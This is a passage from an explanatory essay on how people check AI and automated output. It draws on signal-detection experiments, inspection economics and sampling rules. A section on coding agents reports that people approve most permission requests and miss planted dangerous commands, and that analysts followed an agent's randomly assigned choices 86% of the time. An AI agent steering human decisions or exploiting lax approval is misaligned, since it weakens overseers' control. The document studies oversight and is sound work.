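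| A miss costs 20 times as much | No AI | 20% | 0.2 | −0.80 | 96% | 42% |
| A miss costs 20 times as much | AI flags the item | 83% | 0.01 | −2.28 | over 99% | 90% |
| A miss costs 20 times as much | AI clears the item | 1.3% | 3.8 | 0.67 | 63% | 4.8% |

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal checker misses 88% of the errors the AI leaves behind. She examines each item as carefully as she did without the AI and can tell faulty items from sound ones just as well, but she now needs more evidence before she calls an item faulty.

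If she kept her old criterion of 0.69 on the cleared items, she would catch about 6 of the 10 remaining errors instead of 1. But she would also object to about 34 of the 760 sound items, instead of fewer than one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, catching 5 more errors doesn't justify about 34 more false alarms.

The AI's verdict is just as informative when the stakes are higher. When the AI clears an item, the odds of an error fall by a factor of 19, because it clears 95% of sound items and only 5% of faulty ones. This raises the best c by ln 19 / 2, or 1.47, however bad a miss is. But when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the checker starts from a much lower criterion, so the same rise takes her hit rate from 96% to 63%. She is still right to let through more than a third of the errors the AI missed, because to catch nearly all of them she would have to object to about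 320 of the 760 sound items it cleared.

Over the 1,000 items, the checker and the AI together would make about 33 wrong decisions, compared with 50 for the AI alone and about 112 for the checker alone. But a researcher who planted errors that the AI had missed, and counted how many the checker caught, would see the checker's hit rate fall from 62% to 12% when misses and false alarms are equally bad. That would look like a collapse in vigilance.

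### What people did with a 93%-reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested how close people come to this ideal. They showed 113 people at Flinders University in South Australia images of blue and orange dots and asked them to judge which colour was dominant, as if they were geologists sorting two strains of a mineral. The majority was slight, as each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that showed its answer before the image appeared. The researchers told them that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it. After every image, they learned whether they had been right.

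In the first and third experiments, the aid named a colour and gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. In the second, it named only the colour. The third also had a score, with 5 points added for a correct answer and 5 taken off for a wrong one.

The aid raised people's accuracy from about 84% to about 90%. But they would have reached 93% by always copying the aid, and roughly 96% by making the best use of its yes-or-no verdicts.

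To find out how people combined the aid's judgment with their own, Bartlett and McCarley calculated the d′ that each of seven strategies would have produced. The last column of the table shows how far each prediction was above or below the d′ people achieved in the three experiments combined.

| Strategy | How it works | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the aid's evidence with your own, giving more weight to the better judge | +1.00 |
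| Uniform weighting | Average the two with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Use the best cut-off after each verdict | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "no" only if you and the aid both would | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leave every decision to the better judge | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | When you disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | When you disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

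Optimal weighting sets the upper limit on the combined d′ of person and aid, which is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. It requires the aid to give the strength of its evidence as well as its verdict. People who were shown a number for that strength did no better than those who weren't, so they apparently made little or no use of it.

Probability matching predicted overall performance best, but people probably weren't using it. Following the aid in 93% of disagreements, as matching requires, would have made them agree with it much more often than they did. The fitted criteria suggest a simpler explanation, that people moved their criterion in the right direction after each verdict but only about half as far as they should have. The best criterion was 1.19 after the aid answered "no" (for scoring purposes, "blue") and −1.19 after it answered "yes", while people's averages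 were 0.60 and −0.54.

For someone with a d′ of 2.2, about typical of this group, a criterion of 0.60 would be ideal if the aid were right 79% of the time. That criterion gives a hit rate of 69% on the targets the aid missed, compared with 46% for the criterion that is ideal at the aid's actual accuracy, but it also gives four times as many false alarms. After the aid found nothing, these people caught more of its misses than an ideal checker would, but the extra false alarms made them less accurate overall.

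### Better aids, less efficient use

Psychologists knew about small shifts like this long before they studied AI. They use the term "sluggish beta" for people's tendency to adjust their criterion less than they should when the base rate or the payoffs change. Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from visual inspection, military target detection and the reading of dental images. They also describe an early experiment in which people listened for faint sounds with the help of a visual cue. People mostly gave the cue too little weight, but when it was highly valid, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and rely more on the cue, even though the sound was still the better guide. So people don't always under-rely on a cue, even in simple laboratory tasks.

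If people adjust too little, they should come closest to the ideal when the ideal adjustment is small. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested this with aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. For someone with a d′ of 2.2 who sees equal numbers of both kinds of image, the best criterion after a "no" is about 0.18 with the 60% aid and 1.44 with the 96% aid. The 60% aid didn't improve people's performance, but there was very little to gain from it, so ignoring it was nearly optimal. The two better aids improved performance, but by much less than they could have. In her 2018 doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett says people looked efficient with the poor aid only because the best strategy for a useless aid is to ignore it.

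The finding has held up in a larger experiment. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports on 127 people who did a detection task with and without an aid, while the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance with the aid was always below the contingent criterion optimum, which the paper's online supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, calculates from the formulas above. It was furthest below when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which are the conditions in which people most need to rely on an aid.

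Changing how the aid presents its evidence doesn't seem to help people use it better. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that gave their judgments in various formats, including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. In every format, people did better with the aid than without it but used it inefficiently.

People may be better at using advice from another person than from a machine. In the conference paper *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) reports that pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently than people combined theirs with an automated aid. If so, the difficulty of combining two opinions doesn't fully explain why people use automated aids inefficiently.

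Boskemper and colleagues tried a more realistic task in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021). People searched X-ray images of bags for a knife, with and without a 93%-reliable aid. Across three experiments, they varied when the aid gave its verdict, how certain people could be about what the knife looked like, and how often a bag contained one. The results were similar each time, and worse than in the dot task. Of the strategies considered, following the aid half the time came closest to matching people's performance, and it was also the least efficient.

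A small study of subway screening gives a more favourable picture. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested 18 graduate students with aids that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. When the aid gave a simple "danger" or "safe" verdict, the students' d′ was higher than the aid's own by about 70%, 41% and 11% respectively. The gain over the aid alone should shrink as the aid improves, because there is less for a person to add, so these results need not be another case of people making worse use of better aids.

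Meyer and Kuchar provide a formula that lets us check. They estimate the highest d′ that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together as

√(d′person² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′person × d′aid)

Zhou puts the students' own d′ at roughly 2, and the three aids had a d′ of 1.05, 1.68 and 2.56. The formula limits the students' d′ with these aids to about 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0, and they reached about 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8. With the two better aids, they came close to the limit.

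I wouldn't put much weight on this, since each group had only six students. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, assuming that the participant had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But that rule would probably have excluded most people in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, even though they were told clearly what to do. Excluding such people removes some of the evidence of under-reliance. When Zhou's 90% aid used four graded messages instead of two, the remaining students' average d′ fell to 1.87, well below the aid's own.

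The same formula shows why a person can so easily make a good aid worse. If the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid has a d′ of 2, the best they can do together is about 2.06, according to Meyer and Kuchar. The person can add almost nothing, and if they trust the aid even slightly too little, the pair will do worse than the aid alone. When both have a d′ of 1, they can reach about 1.3 together, which leaves more room for error.

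### A small shift on every item, or copying on some?

These results could also arise if people kept a single cut-off, formed their own opinion, and followed the aid in some fixed share of the cases where it disagreed with them. Bartlett and McCarley found that both models fit their data almost equally well. They preferred the model with two cut-offs because the other fit best only if participants' rates of deferring to the aid were spread evenly from never to always, which seemed implausible.

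Which errors get past both the software and the checker depends heavily on which of these models is right. Suppose the software clears an expense claim for a £9,000 taxi ride. A clerk who has raised her cut-off will still object, because the evidence is strong enough to pass even a high cut-off. A clerk who gives way to the software on half of their disagreements will let the claim through half the time, the same rate as for a doubtful claim for a sandwich.

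Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tried to separate the two. People decided whether numerical readings came from a signal or from noise, and the researchers made the readings more variable for some groups to make the task harder. They compared three models, in which people move their cut-off too little, defer outright to the aid on some trials, or switch at random between these strategies. The third model fitted best, according to the paper's 2022 preprint.

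So a criterion that moves too little is probably only part of the explanation. The same person may give the AI too little weight on one item and accept its verdict without question on the next. Averaging the criterion across items hides this variation. Someone who defers completely on a third of the cleared items and is too suspicious of the rest could have the same overall hit rate as an ideal checker, but she would miss some glaring errors that the ideal checker would catch. It would also be misleading to say that she trusts the AI either too much or too little.

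### Radiologists and the AI's probabilities

Students sorting dots have no expertise to defend and little at stake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists, recruited through companies that provide remote readings. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. They saw each X-ray either alone or with the AI's estimated probabilities of various diseases, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.

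The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. It also improved when the radiologists themselves were unsure and got worse when they were confident. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers said that the AI helped particularly when it was confident that a case was negative. This is the nearest equivalent to the AI finding nothing wrong, so such verdicts may help radiologists despite the average result.

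Extra information can't make an ideal Bayesian less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have combined the evidence badly. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for two kinds of mistake. In *automation neglect*, people give the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own information. In *signal dependence neglect*, they treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both come largely from the same X-ray. The version of the model that best fit the data included both mistakes.

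Suppose a disease has a 20% chance of being present, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies those odds by four, making them even. The AI's output, taken alone, would also multiply the odds by four. If the AI has picked up separate evidence, the odds should rise to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, but if it has only responded to the same shadow, the chance should stay at 50%.

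Now suppose the radiologist always discounts the AI's factor of four to two. She ends up at 67% in both cases. That is too low when the AI has new evidence, so she under-relies on it, and too high when it has none, so she over-relies on it.

Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect alone can't make the AI harmful. People who give good advice too little weight still gain from it, though less than they could. Neglecting the overlap can make them worse off than without the AI. This result fits the difference between the two sets of experiments fairly well. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, a computer program generated the aid's verdicts separately from the images, so there was no overlap to neglect, and people benefited from the aid even though they under-used it. The radiologists did face an overlap, and on average they gained nothing.

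Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. Radiologists still have a role, because they were more accurate when they saw the clinical history, which the AI had no access to.

### Is the benchmark fair?

By the Bayesian benchmark, people often rely too little on good aids when deciding about an item they have examined. But this apparent under-reliance may result from the benchmark's assumptions, which are that the checker knows how reliable the AI is, that her mistakes are independent of the AI's, that the harm from each mistake is fixed and known, and that looking takes her no time or effort.

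Bartlett and McCarley told the people in their experiments that the aid was 93% reliable and gave them feedback after every image. They may still have doubted the figure. People who have used a lot of disappointing software could reasonably suspect an exaggeration, though seeing about 7 mistakes in 100 images should have reassured them.

Outside the laboratory, that suspicion is much easier to defend, because adjusting the criterion too little gives a checker some protection if the AI is worse than advertised. Suppose the AI in the worked example catches 80% of errors, not 95%. It then leaves 40 errors instead of 10, and if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion after a clear verdict is 1.47. A checker who believes the advertised figure and uses 2.17 will catch about 5 of the 40, when she should catch about 13. A checker who moves her criterion only half as far as the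 advertised figure justifies will use 1.43, which is almost exactly right.

Extra checking may be useful because people are slow to notice when a good aid deteriorates. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyzed data from 60 people on aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability and, in some conditions, lost 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. When the loss was small, people were less likely to report it if the aid had started at 90%.

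The independence assumption also held by design in the dots experiments, so a failure of independence can't explain the results there. In real work the assumption often fails. If the errors that the AI misses are also hard for the checker to see, her best criterion is even higher, because her d′ on the cleared items is lower and c = ln β / d′. If misses are 20 times as bad as false alarms and d′ is 1 instead of 2, her hit rate on the errors the AI missed, at the best criterion, falls from 63% to 20%.

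People in these experiments stayed too close to neutral after both verdicts. A strong dislike of missing targets can't explain this, because it would put their criterion below the benchmark after either verdict, and theirs was above the benchmark when the aid reported a target. A reluctance to go against their own eyes could explain both results. The instructions also told them to "use your own best judgement", and some may have felt that copying the aid was cheating.

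At work, nobody usually states how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the benchmark depends heavily on this. A checker who catches 60% of the errors in items the AI has cleared is far too suspicious if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and about right if it is 20 times as bad.

If we dropped the assumption that looking is free and counted the effort of examining each image, what people did with the dots would be even harder to justify, because they worked to reach worse answers than the aid had already given them. But these experiments gave people one task and showed them each image. They measure how people weigh the AI's verdict against evidence they already have, so they can't show whether a busy checker would have gathered the evidence at all. She might read too few forms even if she is too suspicious of the ones she does read.

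How many cleared items the checker should read depends heavily on the stakes. In the worked example, where a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, examining all 770 cleared items catches about 1.2 errors and produces about 0.6 false alarms, so 770 careful inspections prevent a net of about half a mistake.

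## When is it rational to look less carefully as well?

That calculation held the checker's d′ at 2 for every item, as if careful inspection took no effort. Since the effort gains her so little, she has an obvious reason to inspect less carefully, and her d′ will fall if she does.

### What a second look buys

Suppose that each glance at a form gives the clerk a noisy reading of how suspicious it is, and that she averages her readings. More glances don't change the average gap between faulty and sound forms, but they do cancel out some of the noise. With n independent glances, the standard deviation of her average shrinks by a factor of √n. Since d′ is the gap divided by the standard deviation,

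d′ after n glances = √n × d′ after one glance

The checker in the earlier example had a d′ of 2.32 when she worked alone. If she takes half as many glances beside the AI but concentrates just as well during each one, her d′ falls to 2.32/√2, or 1.64. With the same criterion, her hit rate drops from 85% to 76% and her false alarm rate rises from 10% to 17%.

A lower d′ beside an AI may therefore mean only that people spent less time checking, which researchers could also learn by timing them. A drop too large for the shorter time to explain is more interesting. If the checker halves her glances and her d′ falls to 1.2, she is probably also getting less from each glance, perhaps because she is thinking about something else.

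Real glances aren't fully independent. A clerk who misremembers the limit for hotel bills will misjudge the bill every time she looks at it. If any two glances have a correlation of 0.25, extra glances can't raise her d′ above twice its value after one glance. Going from eight glances to four then lowers her d′ only from 2.32 to 2.06. The more her glances repeat the same mistakes, the less she loses by taking fewer glances.

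### All or nothing

The simplest rule for deciding whether to check comes from W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician of quality control. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he compared the cost of inspecting an item, k₁, with the cost of letting a faulty one through, k₂. Inspecting N items costs N × k₁. If a share p of them are faulty, leaving them all uninspected costs N × p × k₂. So inspection pays when

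p > k₁/k₂

On his blog, Michel Baudin (2017) calls this Deming's tipping point, because the best policy switches there from inspecting nothing to inspecting everything. Both costs grow in proportion to the number of items, so if one item is worth inspecting, all of them are.

In the expense office, a full check costs £1 and an average mistake costs £100, so a full check is worth its cost only when the error rate is above 1%. The software leaves an error rate of 0.5%. Counting the employees' losses as well lowers the threshold to 0.25%.

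The rule assumes that inspection finds every fault. If the clerk's check finds only 80% of mistakes, the tipping point rises from 1% to 1.25%, because each £1 check catches fewer of them. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists further assumptions, including that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves and that a faulty part will make it fail. Under those assumptions, a fault that gets past the first inspection costs the factory a repair but never reaches a customer. An expense claim usually gets no final test, so k₂ has to include the harm a mistake does after it leaves the office.

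### Choosing how hard to look

A clerk can also skim. The best amount of effort depends on how the chance of catching an error rises with effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a common formula for this chance, 1 − exp(−αs), where s is effort and α is how good the checker is at finding errors. Under this formula, each minute of checking catches fewer errors than the one before.

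As an illustration with invented numbers, let α be 3, so that full effort (s = 1) catches 95% of errors. Let each unit of effort cost 5 and each caught error be worth 100. The net value of checking an item is

100 × p × [1 − exp(−3s)] − 5s

The checker should keep going until a little more effort catches errors worth exactly what the effort costs. That happens when

300 × p × exp(−3s) = 5

We can rearrange this to

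p × exp(−3s) = 5/300 = 1.67%

The left side is the AI's error rate times the chance that the checker misses an error, which gives the share of items that go out with an error still in them. The right side doesn't depend on the AI.

| AI's error rate | Best effort | Share of errors caught | Items delivered with errors | Cost per item of checking and missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 92% | 1.67% | 5.81 |
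| 10% | 0.60 | 83% | 1.67% | 4.65 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 67% | 1.67% | 3.50 |
| 2% | 0.06 | 17% | 1.67% | 1.97 |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 1% | 1.00 |

As the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the finished work doesn't get any better, because the checker uses the whole benefit to save effort. She is checking only as carefully as is worth the effort, though an observer who saw her hit rate fall from 92% to 17% might well accuse her of loafing. The finished work improves only when the AI's error rate drops below 1.67%, because by then she has stopped checking and can't cut back any further.

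Picking blackberries works similarly. A picker leaves a bush when the remaining berries are too sparse to be worth the time. A fuller bush takes longer to pick, but the picker leaves about the same number of berries behind.

The flat line assumes, among other things, that each unit of effort costs the same. If later effort is more tiring or requires expensive steps such as phoning the hotel, the checker will stop earlier on the items that need the most work. If effort costs 5 × (s + s²/2) instead of 5s, the share of items delivered with errors falls from 2.4% to 1.7% when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%. That is far less than the AI's fivefold improvement.

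The detection formula matters even more. With exp(−3s), every unit of effort removes the same fraction of the errors that remain. If the remaining errors become harder to find as the checker goes on, another formula that Huang and colleagues use, 1 − 1/(1 + αs), may fit better. With the same numbers, delivered errors then fall from 4.1% to 1.8% as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%. So a better AI can lead to better work even while people are still checking.

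A better AI can also lead to worse work, even when the checker is rational. Suppose a new AI cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, but the remaining errors are harder to spot, so that α falls from 3 to 2. Checking is now worthwhile only when the error rate is above 2.5%, so the checker stops, and the error rate in the delivered work rises from 1.67% to 2%. The checker is still better off, because the average cost per item falls from 4.65 to 2.

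The calculation also assumes that she knows the error rate, that the average error does as much harm as before, and that she raises no false alarms. These are large assumptions, so the 1.67% is not a prediction about any real office.

The example shows that ideal checking can be hard to tell apart from not checking. At a 2% error rate, the best light check is worth only 0.03 per item more than no check, so a checker who skips it makes a mistake by the strict standard, but a small one.

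### Attention as an expense

Christopher Sims developed a general economic theory of this kind of choice, *rational inattention*, in the early 2000s. In this theory, people decide how closely to look at something before they act, and looking takes more effort the more uncertainty it removes. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. A form with a 5% chance of a mistake has about 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and one with a 0.5% chance has about 0.05. The clerk has much less to learn from checking the second form, so she should put much less effort into it.

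Detection formulas fix how effort turns into caught errors. Rational inattention instead lets the checker choose what kind of evidence to gather, so her sensitivity and her criterion both follow from the same decision. If a miss and a false alarm each cost r times as much as one bit of information, the best policy leaves errors in a share of the items she approves equal to

1/(1 + 2^r)

With r = 6, that is 1 item in 65, or 1.5%. It stays the same whether the AI gets 20% of items wrong or 5%, while the checker's hit rate falls from 94% to 70%. If the AI gets fewer than 1.5% of items wrong, she approves everything unread. The flat line appears again in this quite different model, though the model also assumes that each unit of attention takes the same effort.

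Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt applied the theory to machine advice in *Human and Machine* (2024). In their model, a machine gives a person accurate but incomplete information, which takes no attention to absorb, and the person decides how much more to find out. They proved that the machine always makes the person's decisions more accurate overall but can make some kinds of error, such as false alarms, more common.

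More surprisingly, they found that the machine can lead people to work harder, and that this happens to those with the least attention to spare, such as people under time pressure. For example, a rushed clerk might approve every form unread because only 1% contain mistakes. Then the office installs the software from the previous section, which flags 95% of faulty forms and 5% of sound ones. A flagged form has a 16% chance of being wrong, which makes it worth checking even in a hurry. The clerk still doesn't read the forms that the software clears, but she now checks the ones it flags.

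The machine in this model may leave things out, but everything it reports is true. A checker looking for residual errors has to worry that the AI has reported something false, so the proof that accuracy always improves doesn't apply to her. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, gained nothing on average from the AI's estimates.

### Do people respond to the price of checking?

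The models assume people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked people recruited online to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. They measured how often people accepted its wrong answers. Some people saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw the AI's route to that exit, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

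When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted wrong answers more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route on the maze made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes, but it helped people accept fewer wrong answers in the hardest ones, where checking without it took the most work. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right, up") didn't help even there, presumably because tracing the directions was nearly as much work as solving the maze. In a small follow-up with 15 people, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

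These results fit the idea that people check when checking takes little effort. But people could also have tried just as hard every time and failed more often when the check was difficult. The experiment on bonuses avoids this ambiguity by varying the reward while keeping the mazes equally hard. In it, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher.

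People apparently could have checked more carefully at the low bonus, since they did so when the bonus was higher. In the practice rounds, the AI got about one maze in five wrong, so a perfect check would earn an average of 10 cents at the high bonus and 0.2 cents at the low one. The experiments usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, so 10 cents was worth 30 seconds of someone's time and 0.2 cents about half a second. Someone working only for the money should have accepted the AI's answers at the low bonus without checking them. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, and the direction of the effect supports them, but they didn't compare people's effort with an optimum.

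### Approving what an agent does

Software developers now make this choice many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. For most of its history, it asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 study by Anthropic of how people used the agent. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%.

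Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each step in advance and instead watch and step in when something goes wrong. That could be a sensible way to save attention if the damage can still be undone when they step in. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as republished by The Greek Courier, Anthropic also cautions that some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit a preference they had all along. The figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who carry on for 750 sessions probably liked the agent to begin with.

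More recently, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users in general approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic suspects many users approve requests by reflex, but most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reader would approve those too. We'd expect the difference between requests and plans if people put their effort where it changes the result. Reading a plan takes a minute and may prevent an hour of work in the wrong direction, whereas most single commands are routine.

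Suppose reading a command properly takes five seconds and a dangerous one would destroy eight hours of work. Under Deming's rule, reading every command is worthwhile only if more than 1 in 5,760 is that dangerous. The threshold would be much lower if a dangerous command could delete a company's customer database.

A research vendor working for Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 commands that auto mode would have allowed, the testers blocked 6, so human approval in practice would have added very little to the automated check.

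Even this doesn't prove the testers were loafing. They were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. The fall over the session could come from fatigue or from what people reasonably learn after 50 harmless requests in a row. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, which it turned on by default for most individual and team plans that August. But "clearly dangerous" commands take only a moment to recognise, and it's hard to believe many professionals would approve one on their own machines after weighing the risks.

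People may also follow an agent's lead on decisions that they are supposed to make themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which favoured an option that the researchers had assigned at random. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If both options were defensible, as Anthropic says they often are for such questions, the analysts would have gained little by second-guessing the agent on any one question. But even if each deferral was reasonable, together they would leave the agent making most of the decisions.

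The amount to check is also growing. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic estimated in a study of its own staff that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. Reading everything is no longer a realistic standard for such employees, so they have to choose what to read.

### What a clean record is worth

Checking an item can catch an error in it, which is the only benefit considered so far. It also shows whether the AI is still as reliable as it used to be, and a calculation that treats every item separately leaves this out. A clerk who stops checking because the error rate is 0.5% won't notice when an update raises it to 5%.

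After thoroughly checking about 300 random items without finding an error, a clerk can be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n items would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. As a rule of thumb, n clean checks put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n. If one error turns up, the clerk needs about 470 checks in total to reach the same conclusion. If her checks find only 80% of errors, she needs about 370 clean ones.

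By this rule of thumb and Deming's, the office needs about 3 × k₂/k₁ clean checks to show that the error rate is below the tipping point k₁/k₂. Each check costs k₁, so together they cost about 3 × k₂, or three times the harm of a single error. For expense claims that comes to £300, or about ten hours of the clerk's time. If an error would cost £100,000, the office would need 300,000 clean checks and would probably never complete that many, so a good record alone can't justify checking less when errors are rare and disastrous.

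If none of the developer's 750 sessions ended in disaster, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of such sessions do. That may be enough for a hobby project. But her record includes only the disasters she would have noticed, and a stolen password might not come to light for months. It also covers only the kind of work she was doing and the version of the agent she had at the time.

Track records go out of date, so it can be worth checking a few items even after the error rate has fallen below the tipping point. Suppose the office's software leaves mistakes in 0.5% of 1,000 forms a month, and the clerk fully checks 50 forms chosen at random. This costs £50 and prevents about £25 in losses. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, she has a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake in that month's sample. The office can then return to full checking, which would cost £1,000 a month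 and prevent £5,000 in losses. If nothing else would have revealed the problem, the sample is worth its cost even if the chance of such a rise in errors is only about 1 in 150 each month.

She would also find a mistake in 22% of the months when nothing had changed, so after finding one mistake she should check a larger sample before deciding whether to go back to checking everything.

Factories have used rules of this kind for decades. In *acceptance sampling*, a buyer inspects a random sample from each delivery (a "lot") and returns the lot if too many of the sampled items are faulty. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that organisations can do the same with their own administrative records. The best-known rules, in the American military standard MIL-STD-105, also adjust the amount of inspection to the supplier's record. After ten accepted lots in a row, if production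 is steady, the buyer may switch to reduced inspection. For a lot of 1,000 items, this typically cuts the sample from 80 to 32.

One rejected lot ends reduced inspection. If two lots out of five fail under normal inspection, the buyer moves to tightened inspection, which tolerates fewer faults, and returns to normal only after accepting five lots in a row. If a supplier stays on tightened inspection for ten lots, the buyer stops sampling until the supplier improves its quality. It makes sense for the buyer to regain trust more slowly than it loses it, because a few failures are much stronger evidence of a problem than a few successes are of its absence.

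Deming thought acceptance sampling was a waste of money. His rule supports this when the buyer already knows the error rate, because a sample then adds no useful information and the cheapest policy is to inspect everything or nothing. Michel Baudin's blog describes a similar policy, in which a company accepts parts from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspects every part from new or doubtful ones. Sampling is worthwhile only when the error rate is uncertain or might change, as it might with an AI whose developer updates it every few weeks.

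A clerk who gradually checks less, without following a rule, can easily reach a point where nothing prompts her to check more. Once she stops opening the forms, she finds no mistakes, and finding no mistakes is what persuaded her to relax. Under the military standard, by contrast, the buyer still inspects 32 items in every lot of 1,000, however good the supplier's record.

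## Do inspection experiments show loafing or rational reliance?

Unlike a buyer who follows the military standard, most people who check an AI's work can't look up how many items to inspect, so we need experiments to find out whether they cut back their checking too far. In the experiments closest to the clerk's job, researchers give participants a series of items that a robot or a colleague has supposedly inspected first, and count how many of the remaining errors the participants catch.

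### The robot that missed five defects

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had students search pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Each student inspected 320 boards in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The pictures were blurred except in a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took.

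One group worked alone. The other received boards that an industrial robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects it had found. The robot moved as if it were inspecting the boards, but the researchers had placed the marks. They told this group to find any defects the robot had missed and to remove any wrong marks. Neither group received feedback.

The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed 5 of the 24 in the fourth. The students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five (85%), and the students paired with the robot found 3.30 (66%).

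The analysis covered 42 students. A rank-based test of their scores gave U = 148.5 and Z = −1.83, with a reported p of .029. A two-sided test would give about .067 for that Z, so the reported figure fits a one-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that the robot group would do worse, but the result isn't strong evidence.

The two groups seemed to search equally hard. On average they uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds a board to about 11, probably through practice. Neither the area (p = .395) nor the time (p = .708) differed significantly between them. Both groups also said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. However, the tests of area and time left out the fourth block, the one where the robot missed defects, and the experiment was only large enough to detect big differences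 between the groups.

### The case for loafing

Someone who sensibly checks less should gain something by it, usually time. The students with the robot apparently spent as long on each board as the others and found less. They had no second task, and their instructions were to find what the robot had missed. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that they kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered.

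An earlier experiment makes this more plausible. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault for 42 of the students, who could check its diagnosis against the system's readings before ordering a repair. After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 accepted it. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

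Of those 18, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, but those who accepted the diagnosis went through the readings at their usual pace.

In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and 5 of them had opened everything they needed. Four of those 5 couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Four people aren't many, but only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had a similar memory gap.

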